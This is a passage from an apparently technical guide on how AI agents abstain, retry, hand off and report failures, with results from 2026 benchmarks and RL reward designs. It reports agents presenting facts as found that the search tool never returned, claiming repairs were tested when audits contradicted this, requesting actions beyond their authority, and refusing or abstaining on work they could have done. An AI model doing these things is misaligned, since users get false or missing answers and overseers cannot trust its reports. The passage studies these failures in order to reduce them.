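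The limit may also be one nobody thought to check. In an early run of their experiment, Tamang and colleagues found that Gemini had sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The grader recorded this as a wrong answer, though another test might record it as an abstention.

Abstentions on unanswerable questions are worth reading in the same way, because an agent can abstain for the wrong reason. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten models multi-step questions in which one step had no valid answer. Depending on the model, 85% to 98% of explicit refusals named the real problem. Some of the others occurred because the agent failed at an earlier step that it could have solved. An ordinary test counts these as correct abstentions, but on an answerable question the same failure would lead to a false refusal.

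### Giving the agent another attempt

Liang and colleagues also tested whether diagnosing a failed run can help correct it. GPT-5.5 read the log, picked the step where the run had gone wrong and wrote a specific correction, and the agent resumed from that step. This fixed 17.4% of Kimi-K2.6's wrong answers on a set of questions about recent facts, compared with 9.4% for restarting the run. A general instruction to reconsider, inserted at the same step, fixed only 5.6%, perhaps because the agent's earlier mistakes were still in its context.

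The diagnoses are far from reliable. GPT-5.5 correctly identified both the step and the cause in 38% of the runs that experts had labelled. The method also requires knowing that the run failed. This is easier to establish for an abstention than for a wrong answer, because the harness can detect that the agent gave no answer.

A second attempt can also turn a warranted abstention into a wrong answer. Suppose it converts 60% of false refusals into right answers and 10% of warranted abstentions into wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, it adds 27 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If only 20 are unanswerable, it adds about 29 right answers and fewer than 2 wrong ones. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9 (L = 9), the second attempt lowers the score by 45 points in the first case and raises it by 15 in the second.

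### When a tool fails

Tool errors cause many false refusals that a retry would prevent. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server. Every task had another way to reach the answer, and a retry after a timeout succeeded half the time. Still, 25% of runs with a timeout ended without a result, as did 39% with a locked database and 78% with denied access to a file. The researchers classify these runs as honest failures, which are safer than invented answers. But most are false refusals in the sense used here, because the agents could have completed the tasks.

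A tool error in the log did not necessarily cause the abstention. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar rates of tool errors in the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed and those it failed. A builder can check by replacing the error with the tool's correct response and rerunning the agent from that point.

The harness can handle many temporary errors before the agent sees them. The harness in *EffGen* (2026) retries a failed call up to three times, after waits of one, two and four seconds. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, as in Kaynar and colleagues' test, three retries resolve 87.5% of temporary errors. *ChromaFlow* (2026) points out that retrying after a permanent error, such as a missing file, only wastes time.

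Repeating a call that changes something can do harm, unlike repeating a search. If a request to create an order times out, the order may already exist, and a retry could create a second one. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified only if the first request certainly had no effect and can have none later, or if the tool guarantees that a repeat with the same identifying key creates nothing new. When the prompt also included an invalid key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid one in 39 of 40 decisions if the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 if it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". It is safer for the harness to attach the key than to let the model choose it.

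Some errors require outside help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature handoff" for when an agent calls in a person before making reasonable attempts to recover.

### Retrying, switching tools or giving up

It is hard to judge whether an agent gave up too soon if errors occur at random, because a sensible retry may fail through bad luck. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, therefore decide before each run which of these situations the agent will face:

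- The original tool still works, apart from occasional errors, so the agent should retry.
- The tool is blocked for the whole run, but another can do the same job, so the agent should switch.
- Every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the task to a person.

They added these situations to existing tests of customer service and tool use. Apart from the blocked tools, they set 40% of calls to fail, either with a visible error or by returning incomplete, outdated or wrong data. Seven models, tested on ten sets of tasks, did worse in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

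In two of the published runs, a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave up after a single error. In the first, it had changed a customer's address and exchanged an item, and only had to cancel another order. When the order lookup reported a missing field, the model immediately transferred the customer to a person. In the second, a search for the customer by name and postcode returned garbled data, and the model transferred the customer without trying the search by email address.

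The researchers tried two remedies. The first added text to the agent's instructions that listed how often runs had recovered from each kind of error, which tools could replace each other, and some rules, such as retrying at least once and transferring the customer only after retries and alternatives were exhausted. The second trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on runs that included all three situations. The table gives the share of 402 retail tasks, none of which appeared in training, that Qwen3-4B completed.

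| Version | No failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Recovery text | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The text helped more than the training, and it takes much less effort to try. Most of its benefit came from the rules and the list of alternatives, which alone raised success by 10.5 points on the full set of 1,339 tasks. The recovery statistics alone raised it by 1.7 points. The test used a deliberately severe failure rate of 40% of calls. When only 5% of calls failed, both remedies together still raised success by 9 points.

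The agent completed more tasks, but these figures don't measure whether it gave up at the right times. Neither the training reward nor the tests gave credit for stopping in runs where every route was blocked. After such runs were added to the training, the share of all runs that ended in a transfer rose from 23.7% to 33.3%, but Chen and colleagues do not claim that these transfers were correct. A builder who copies the method should count transfers separately for each of the three situations.

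### A search tool that can refuse

An agent's caution can come from its instructions, from too high a reward for abstaining during training, or from its tools. To test the instructions, a builder can rerun false refusals without the cautious wording and see whether the agent now answers. Cautious wording sometimes does little harm. The warnings that Xie and colleagues tested lowered answer accuracy by less than two points.

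*Search Engines Never Say No*, from October 2026, has the search tool withhold results that look poor and report that it found nothing reliable. If the tool withholds good results by mistake, the agent never sees the evidence and may falsely refuse. Someone reading the log might then conclude that the evidence did not exist, so the harness should record the withheld passages.

The researchers ran each of the 557 questions twice, once with the full index and once without the articles that answered it. The agents could search up to eight times and were not told that the tool might refuse. In the ideal version, the tool was set to refuse every search for an unanswerable question. In the realistic version, a small statistical model used the search engine's scores to estimate whether a search had succeeded. The researchers set its threshold on other questions so that the tool refused a search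 in at most 5% of answerable runs.

The prompt told agents to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually obeyed the ideal tool, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rarely did. The table averages each group's results over both sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen3 and Haiku: abstain on unanswerable | Qwen3 and Haiku: right on answerable | Sonnet and Opus: abstain on unanswerable | Sonnet and Opus: right on answerable |
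|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | 24.4% | 37.5% | 1.4% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary tool with prompt | 32.3% | 37.7% | 17.3% | 55.7% |
| Refusing tool, realistic | 33.3% | 36.9% | 1.8% | 54.6% |
| Refusing tool, ideal | 83.7% | 37.5% | 3.2% | 54.0% |

For the first group, the ideal tool beat the prompt by 51 points, and wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The realistic tool beat the prompt by only one point because it did not detect most of the unsuccessful searches. The ideal tool's unchanged accuracy on answerable questions does not count in its favor, since it never refused a search for one of them.

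Sonnet and Opus responded better to the prompt, but it also reduced correct answers. On the set of real search queries, Opus abstained on 21.4% of the unanswerable questions with the prompt, up from 0.4%. Its right answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. If answers from memory are acceptable, most of the answers that the prompt removed were therefore correct. *Search-R1* almost never abstained under the same explanatory refusal, and often presented facts as found when the tool had never returned them.

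The wording of the refusal greatly affected how often the agents abstained. With the ideal tool, the three agents in the first group abstained on about 79% of unanswerable questions when they received an empty list or a bare code. A sentence explaining that the index might lack the information raised this to 84%, and adding a suggestion to try a different query or answer "unknown" raised it to 92%. When the tool returned the usual passages with a low-confidence warning, the agents abstained on only 29%.

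The 5% limit did not hold for every agent. The realistic tool wrongly refused at least one search on 5% to 7% of answerable questions for Qwen3-8B and 12% to 14% for Haiku. The researchers had set the threshold using Qwen3-8B's queries. Haiku searched four to six times per question, compared with once or twice for Qwen3-8B, so the tool had more chances to make a mistake. A builder should therefore set the threshold using complete runs of the agent that will use the tool.

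An agent can still answer correctly after the tool wrongly refuses. Haiku's accuracy did not fall, perhaps because the model could search again. Qwen3-32B usually searched only once, and its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 32.0% to 28.3%. These figures do not directly measure false refusals.

Better detectors caught more of the unsuccessful searches. With a model that scores each passage's relevance and a limit of 10%, Qwen3-8B abstained on 45% of the unanswerable questions in both sets, and its accuracy on answerable ones stayed within two points of the original. A stricter filter used a language model to reject passages that were merely on topic. On HotpotQA, this raised Haiku's abstention accuracy from 40.7% to 57.3% but lowered its answer accuracy from 54.0% to 45.3%. If a correct abstention and a right answer count equally, the stricter filter improves the overall score only when more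 than about a third of users' questions are unanswerable.

### What 51 questions can show

A better search method can reduce false refusals without making the agent less careful. Tamang and colleagues compared several systems, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 51 questions about a 780-page Indian government financial report. Five of the questions had no answer in the report. Some of the systems used vector search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning.

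| System | Right, of 51 | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with vector search | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent with plain text search | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vector search | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Single keyword search | 26 | 7 | 2 |

The agent with vector search never made up an answer to an unanswerable question. Of the 46 questions that could be answered from the report, however, it declined 8, failed another 29 and got only 9 right. It also gave 21 answers with figures that were not in the text it had retrieved, more than any other system. Given these errors, the researchers are too kind in calling it simply reticent. The same model with plain text search declined no answerable question and invented no answer to an unanswerable one.

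With only five unanswerable questions, a score of zero invented answers is weak evidence that an agent rarely invents them. An agent that invents answers to 45% of such questions would still have a 5% chance of inventing none in five. Even the gap between four invented answers and none could easily be luck. If two systems were equally likely to fail and their results differed on four questions, the same system would do better on all four one time in eight.

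The evidence on false refusals is somewhat better. Eight false refusals out of 46 is 17%, with a margin of error from about 9% to 31%. Chance alone would produce a difference as lopsided as eight to zero between the two agents less than 1% of the time, so the search tool probably did affect how often the agent gave up with this model and this document. The result may not carry over to other documents. The comparison was also not neutral, because the researchers built one of the competing systems and, during the study, added questions of kinds they knew were difficult for vector search.

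## Ending the run and reporting the failure

When the budget runs out or a stopping rule ends the search early, the run still has to return something. There are five common endings.

| Ending | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A technical message, or nothing | The findings so far are lost unless the builder saved them |
| Stock message | The same sentence for every failure | It cannot give the reason for this failure |
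| Forced answer without tools | An answer from the evidence so far or from memory | A guess may look like a finding |
| Abstention | A statement that the agent has no answer, ideally with the reason | Another search might have found one |
| Handoff | A person who takes over, with a report of what the agent tried | It takes up that person's time |

An error suits a program that runs unattended, because the calling code can detect it reliably. If the agent returned a stock message instead, the code might store that message as if it were an answer.

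Forcing an answer every time is usually a mistake. Suppose 100 runs reach the limit and a forced answer would be right in 30 of them. With L = 1, giving all 100 answers scores 30 − 70 = −40. Suppose the agent also states its confidence in each answer, and 25 answers, 20 of them right, have confidence above the 50% threshold. Giving only those 25 answers scores 20 − 5 = 15, and the other 75 runs can end in an abstention or a handoff. To allow this, the harness can reserve one last model call, with the tools switched off, in which the model gives an answer, its confidence, and a report to use if the confidence is not above the threshold.

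### What three frameworks do at the limit

Many builders use a ready-made harness. Three widely used ones end the run without an answer by default.

| Framework | Default limit | At the limit | What the user sees if the builder adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | 25 "super-steps" | It raises `GraphRecursionError` | The application's own error message or a crash, with no partial answer |
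| OpenAI Agents SDK (JavaScript) | 10 turns | It raises `MaxTurnsExceededError` | The same |
| Claude Agent SDK | None | It returns a result marked `error_max_turns`, and a single-shot query then raises an error | The same, though the application also gets the cost and a session ID |

The LangGraph figures come from its maker, LangChain, whose documentation listed them as of November 2026. Super-steps are harder to count than tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi reported a run of 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. Another user explained that each model call counts as one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many run in parallel. By that count, the default limit allows about 12 model calls. Some add-ons that run before or after each model call also use super-steps, and having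 one before and one after would cut the number to six.

After the error, LangGraph doesn't return the partial result to the caller. The forum reply suggests saving the state after each step, or ending the run normally through separate limits on model and tool calls. LangGraph's own limit can then be set well above these, to guard against endless loops. LangChain's older guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, describes a counter of remaining steps that the program can check to finish in time.

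OpenAI gives the default of 10 turns in its release notes for the JavaScript version of its SDK, and developers can switch the limit off. On the company's forum, the post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* describes a run that had apparently done some of its work, but whose last tool result the developer could not retrieve. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the Python version from early 2026, a builder can supply a function that returns a message instead of the error. The guide's example is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." In that example, the agent has three turns to analyse a long transcript, so the limit may be at fault rather than the request. (The same guide uses "handoff" for passing a task to another agent, not to a person.)

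An agent built with the Claude Agent SDK runs until the model finishes, unless the builder limits its turns or spending. Anthropic recommends a spending limit for agents in production. The final written reply counts as a turn. In the documentation's example, the agent uses three turns to run tests, read the code, fix it and run the tests again, and a fourth to report the result. With a limit of three, it would fix the bug but stop before telling the user. The application can use the session ID to resume such a run with everything the agent had read and done.

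In any of the three, a builder who wants an abstention or a handoff at the limit therefore has to add it. The simplest way is to set a lower limit in one's own code that leaves enough turns for the last call. The log should still mark these runs as truncated, because the agent did not choose to stop.

### What the report should contain

A user who gets no answer has to decide whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere, try again later or give up. The report should help with that decision by covering:

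- what the agent looked for, and in which sources
- what it found, including partial results
- which kind of failure occurred
- its best guess, if it has one, with the probability that the guess is right
- what would make an answer possible

The kind of failure matters most, because three quite different situations can produce the same apology.

| Statement | What the agent needs to have seen | What the user can do |
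|---|---|---|
| "No answer exists" | A source that states this, proof that the premise is false, or a record known to be complete | Correct or drop the question |
| "I did not find an answer" | Searches that worked but returned nothing useful | Try other sources or other queries |
| "The search tool failed" | Error messages, or results unrelated to any of the queries | Try again later or use another tool |

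Searches that find nothing can't justify the first statement on their own, because six of them in the earlier model still left a 6% to 34% chance that the sources held the answer. Six timeouts would have left the estimate at its original 80%. If four searches ran to completion and two timed out, the report should give both numbers.

Take the question about the Colorado orogeny again, with the article on the High Plains missing. A bad report would be:

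> There is no information available about the elevation of this area.

This presents a failed search as a fact about the world. It also leaves out the name of the area, which the agent had found and which would let the user look up the elevation in a minute. A better report would be:

> I did not find the elevation range. According to Wikipedia's article on the Colorado orogeny, the eastern sector extends into the High Plains. I searched this copy of Wikipedia for "High Plains", "High Plains (United States)" and "High Plains elevation". All three searches worked, but none returned an elevation for the region. From memory, the range is roughly 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and I am about 60% confident in that. You could check it in an atlas or in the current online Wikipedia.

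The report should include the 60% only if it comes from labelled runs, as described earlier. A guess is also riskier in some settings than in others, since people copy figures without their caveats. In the penicillin allergy example, the report should contain no guess. If the user knows the missing fact, as in Baidya's redundancy case, the agent should ask for it instead of filing a report.

The harness can fill in the queries, the sources and the error messages from its log. This saves tokens and prevents the model from listing searches it never made. The model then has to write only the findings, the guess and the suggestion.

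### Reports from one agent to another

In some systems, an agent reports first to another agent. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shopping platform Shopify's assistant for merchants, in which a coordinator passes each request to a smaller, specialised agent. The smaller agents tended to answer everything. When a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the agent that selects groups of customers had no filter for gender or age, so it searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old". No customer had those tags, and the assistant told the merchant that it had found no such customers, when in fact it had been unable to search by gender or age.

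The researchers trained the smaller agents to return a category and a short reason when they could not carry out a request. The examples below are theirs.

| Category | Request | Reason returned | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale | It is unclear what would indicate interest in wholesale | Asks, and suggests signs such as large orders |
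| Insufficient input | Buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | The intended products are missing | Asks which products the merchant means |
| Missing capability | Male customers between 30 and 50 | Filters for gender and age are unavailable | Explains this and offers filters that exist |
| Misrouting | Customers who visited several times but never bought | Another agent has to do part of the work | Has that agent tag the repeat visitors, then selects them |

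On 4,000 test requests, the share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. When the four categories were described in the prompt, without training, the share was only 70.5%. The improvement came almost entirely from the agent that selects customers, where about 24% of requests called for an abstention. Results barely changed for an agent that reports on sales and other business figures, where fewer than 2% of requests called for one.

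A language model graded those responses, but experts also reviewed sessions from 2,000 requests made in June 2026. They rated 84% of the new system's sessions as successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing one. When the smaller agents abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they failed to abstain on 30% of the requests where they should have.

These results support abstaining, but they are weaker evidence for giving reasons. Xie and colleagues did not test a version that abstained without an explanation, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the reasons. The four categories also need additions before a search agent can use them. The agents in this study translate requests into database queries, and no category covers a search that found nothing or a tool that broke.

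### Agents that need outside help

ImpasseBench, published in October 2026, tests whether coding agents hand off a task that they can't finish alone. Chen and colleagues took 102 software repair tasks from ten Python projects and added twelve kinds of blocker, though two of them fit only some of the tasks. They fall into four groups:

- Six create a barrier that only outside help can remove, such as a read-only disk or a missing package that the agent cannot install.
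- Three prevent the agent from testing its repair but still let it write one.
- Two are temporary and clear after one or two failed calls.
- One removes the bug beforehand, so the agent should report that there is nothing to repair.

Eight models had up to 80 steps to attempt each task. This limit was generous, since 98.5% of the runs with no blocker or a temporary one finished within it. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and blocker with and without a handoff tool, for a total of 19,371 runs.

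To judge when an agent should have stopped, the researchers listed the evidence that reveals each blocker, but didn't show the agents these lists. A program then marked the step at which a run had collected all the evidence for a blocker. If the source files belong to the system administrator, for example, the agent needs a refused edit and either a listing of the files' owner or a refused attempt to change their permissions. If the connection to the working environment is lost, the agent needs three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two.

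Without the handoff tool, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, on average by about the eighth step. Yet 33.5% of these runs used all 80 steps. Agents made an average of 39 more tool calls after the evidence was sufficient, although they could have stopped honestly at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified.

The handoff tool ends the run and files a ticket that describes the blocker and the help needed. Agents given the tool were also told to use it for lasting problems they could not fix themselves, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction. Among pairs of runs in which both had sufficient evidence, the share that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. (The 33.5% above covers all runs without the tool, including the few that never collected the evidence.)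 The number of calls made after collecting sufficient evidence fell from 39 to 17.5. Agents with the tool acted on the evidence more often but did not find it any sooner.

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages do not show. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of the runs that needed outside help, and the last is the share of tickets with enough information for the recipient to act.

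| Model | Reached the limit, no tool | Reached the limit, with tool | Filed a ticket | Ticket sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
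| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

Four models account for nearly all the runs that exhausted their step budgets, and they wasted their steps in different ways. After Kimi K2.5 permanently lost the connection, 79% of its calls were exact copies of earlier ones, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A harness that rejects repeated calls would therefore have caught Kimi K2.5 but not Claude Haiku 4.5.

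Some agents also requested actions they had no authority to take. In the runs needing outside help, every such request the researchers detected came after the evidence was sufficient. The tool cut the share of runs with such a request after that point from 3.89% to 0.68%, though shorter runs also give agents less opportunity to make one.

A read-only disk produces an error message that names the problem, but a search agent seldom gets evidence this clear, because a missing article only produces poor results. The figures show that agents often fail to stop even when the evidence is plain, so builders have little reason to expect better behaviour when it is ambiguous.

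### A monitor for agents that ignore the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the handoff tool, so Chen and colleagues added a rule-based monitor to its harness. The monitor detects related failures, such as a refused edit, a listing of the file's owner and a refused permission change for the same file. After the tool result, it then adds a message that combines these observations, prompts the model to review what it can still do, and includes a partly completed ticket, though the model may still carry on.

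They tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five barriers each, which gave 510 runs with the monitor and 510 without. Whenever the agent handed off, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. The gain in completed repairs would probably be smaller in practice, because most support desks don't fix every problem immediately, as the script did.

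Most of the gain came from two kinds of barrier. When the agent could not write to the source files, handoffs rose from 4 to 79 out of 102 with the monitor, and repairs rose from 2 to 43. When it could not read them, handoffs rose from 12 to 51 and repairs from 4 to 26. Results did not improve for lost connections. The monitor sends no message about these, because a few failures can't show whether the loss is permanent. Many of the extra handoffs failed a stricter check, which required sufficient evidence and an accurate, complete ticket. Of the 217 handoffs with the monitor, 108 passed this check, compared with none of the 83 without it.

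On 149 tasks without a blocker, the agent solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The difference is probably due to chance, since the monitor never sent a message in these runs, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of several points.

### Handing off too soon

The handoff tool also led some agents to give up on problems that would have gone away on their own. When the connection failed for only two calls, 10 of the 816 runs with the tool ended in a handoff, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. None of the ten had saved a repair.

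GPT-5.6 Terra handed off in all 102 of its runs with the permanent fault and in 9 of its 102 runs with the temporary one. That 9 is a small share, but temporary faults may be far more common in practice than permanent ones. If 95 out of 100 lost connections were temporary, the model would make about eight unnecessary handoffs for every five justified ones.

All ten premature handoffs came in runs where the editing tool was the first tool to fail. In 14 other runs where the editor failed first, the same two models kept going. All 14 runs produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In ten of the 14, the agent never tried the editor again and made its changes through the command line. An instruction to try another tool before handing off would fit these cases better than an instruction to retry the same one.

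Automatic retries by the harness might prevent some of these handoffs. Chen and colleagues tested them only with Qwen3-Coder 30B, which had recovered from the temporary loss of connection in all 102 runs without them, so the study could not show a benefit.

### What the tickets left out

GPT-5.6 Terra graded 3,149 tickets without being shown which model had written them. It rated 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to act and the rest as needing clarification. Almost all the tickets fully described the blocker, the help needed and the condition for resuming work, but only 64.3% fully described the agent's progress. A full description covered what the agent had finished, what remained and whether it had tested the result. Of the tickets that needed clarification, 97% did not fully describe progress.

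The form is a likely cause, because it had fields for the evidence, the recovery attempts and the request, but none for progress. A builder can add one. For a search agent, this field would hold partial findings, such as the name of the High Plains. The grades call for some caution, because the researchers did not measure how well they agree with human judgment. The grader also saw only the task and the ticket, so a false ticket could still score well.

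The agents' claims to have tested their repairs are even harder to assess. Agents marked 5,674 repairs as verified across the runs that had a lasting blocker, no blocker or a bug that was already gone. The researchers' audit confirmed 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left the rest unresolved, so the true rate of false claims could be almost anything. A harness that records each test run and its result could mark repairs as verified itself.

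## Training agents to abstain

How readily an agent abstains depends heavily on what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, a program scores each final answer, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn which search queries to send without being shown examples.

A low score on a very hard question is no sign of a bad attempt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, therefore has the model attempt each question several times and compares those attempts with each other. The result is a figure called the advantage:

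advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

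### How agents learn never to abstain

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The instructions allowed any number of searches before the model had to answer, and did not mention abstaining. Because "I don't know" matched no reference answer, it earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

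For most of their results, Jin and colleagues used an older method, PPO, which compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. With either method, a guess earns more reward on average than an abstention, as in right-or-wrong tests, so the agent gradually stops abstaining.

The training improved the search. The 7-billion-parameter version answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 30.4% for the same model with a single retrieval step. But the trained agent almost never abstained when its source failed, as described earlier.

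*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this reward affects abstention in a model without tools. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on questions from Natural Questions, its correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and its abstentions fell from 6.0% to zero.

### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the earlier scoring rule with L = 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

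Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with two right answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers. The rewards add up to −1, so the average is −0.125, and the standard deviation is 0.78. The advantages are:

- right answer: (1 + 0.125) / 0.78 = +1.44
- abstention: (0 + 0.125) / 0.78 = +0.16
- wrong answer: (−1 + 0.125) / 0.78 = −1.12

The table compares this with the two-valued reward and adds two other groups.

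| Eight attempts | Reward | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 3 abstentions, 3 wrong | 1 or 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 3 abstentions, 3 wrong | 1, 0 or −1 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | 1 or 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 abstentions, 5 wrong | 1, 0 or −1 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 right, 2 abstentions, 1 wrong | 1, 0 or −1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

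With three values, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When Llama could read retrieved documents, training with the three-valued reward reduced its wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-valued reward gave slightly more right answers (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). The three-valued reward is better if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

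They also tried other rewards for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong, and with +0.5 it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. They conclude that 0 works best, but they judged the results by right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes L = 1. A reward of 0.5 sets the threshold at 75%, which suits L = 3. With L = 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 points per 100 questions, while the one trained with a reward of 0 scores −1.6. A builder should therefore set the training reward to match the real harm of an error.

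### The collapse into constant abstention

With the three-valued reward, a model sometimes learns to abstain on everything, which Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap". Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong, so most of the groups of attempts that affect how often it abstains contain only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining has a positive advantage in these groups, so the model abstains more before it has learned to answer better. Once every attempt is an abstention, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

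Llama quickly reached 100% abstention when trained on Natural Questions with small batches of 64. Larger batches prevented complete collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83% of the test questions after training with the three-valued reward, and its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

The trap explains why a model abstains on questions it can't answer, but not why it also stops answering those it can. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a more general account. They show mathematically that a simplified model can drift towards constant abstention under three conditions:

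- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal that all questions share, so a push towards abstaining on hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Abstaining is something the model can choose to do during training.

Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull the trained model back towards it. But if the model answers with probability p, the gradients from the penalty and the reward both contain the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.001 at p = 0.1%, so both gradients shrink as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

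Group comparison can also distort the penalty for wrong answers. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. For a model that rarely answers, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and a threshold the builder set at 90% falls to 50%.

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models. They chose a mix of questions that would meet the first condition, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. On 500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. The collapse did not happen when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter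 version also collapsed, then partly recovered after about 6,000 steps.

The results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fit the first condition well. The researchers trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite-3.3-2B abstains | Qwen-3-4B abstains |
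|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%, so answering every question would have earned them an average of −0.06 and +0.35 points per question, respectively. Granite's abstentions rose sharply once the reward for abstaining exceeded −0.06. For Qwen, the reward never exceeded 0.35. These results are only suggestive because they come from two models and about 100 test questions, but a builder can compare the reward for abstaining with a model's average score for answering before training it.

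Meeting the condition does not always lead to collapse. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the Qwen model without documents got 30.6% of CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong before training, so answering lost points on average. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions.

Training can also have the opposite problem and leave a model that never abstains, because it can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers.

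### Adjusting the reward to the question

Gao and colleagues avoid the trap by training in two stages with a reward that depends on the whole group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn 1, and abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage, half of the questions instead use the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, under which the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. The model can therefore improve its answers before the second stage applies the new reward to every question.

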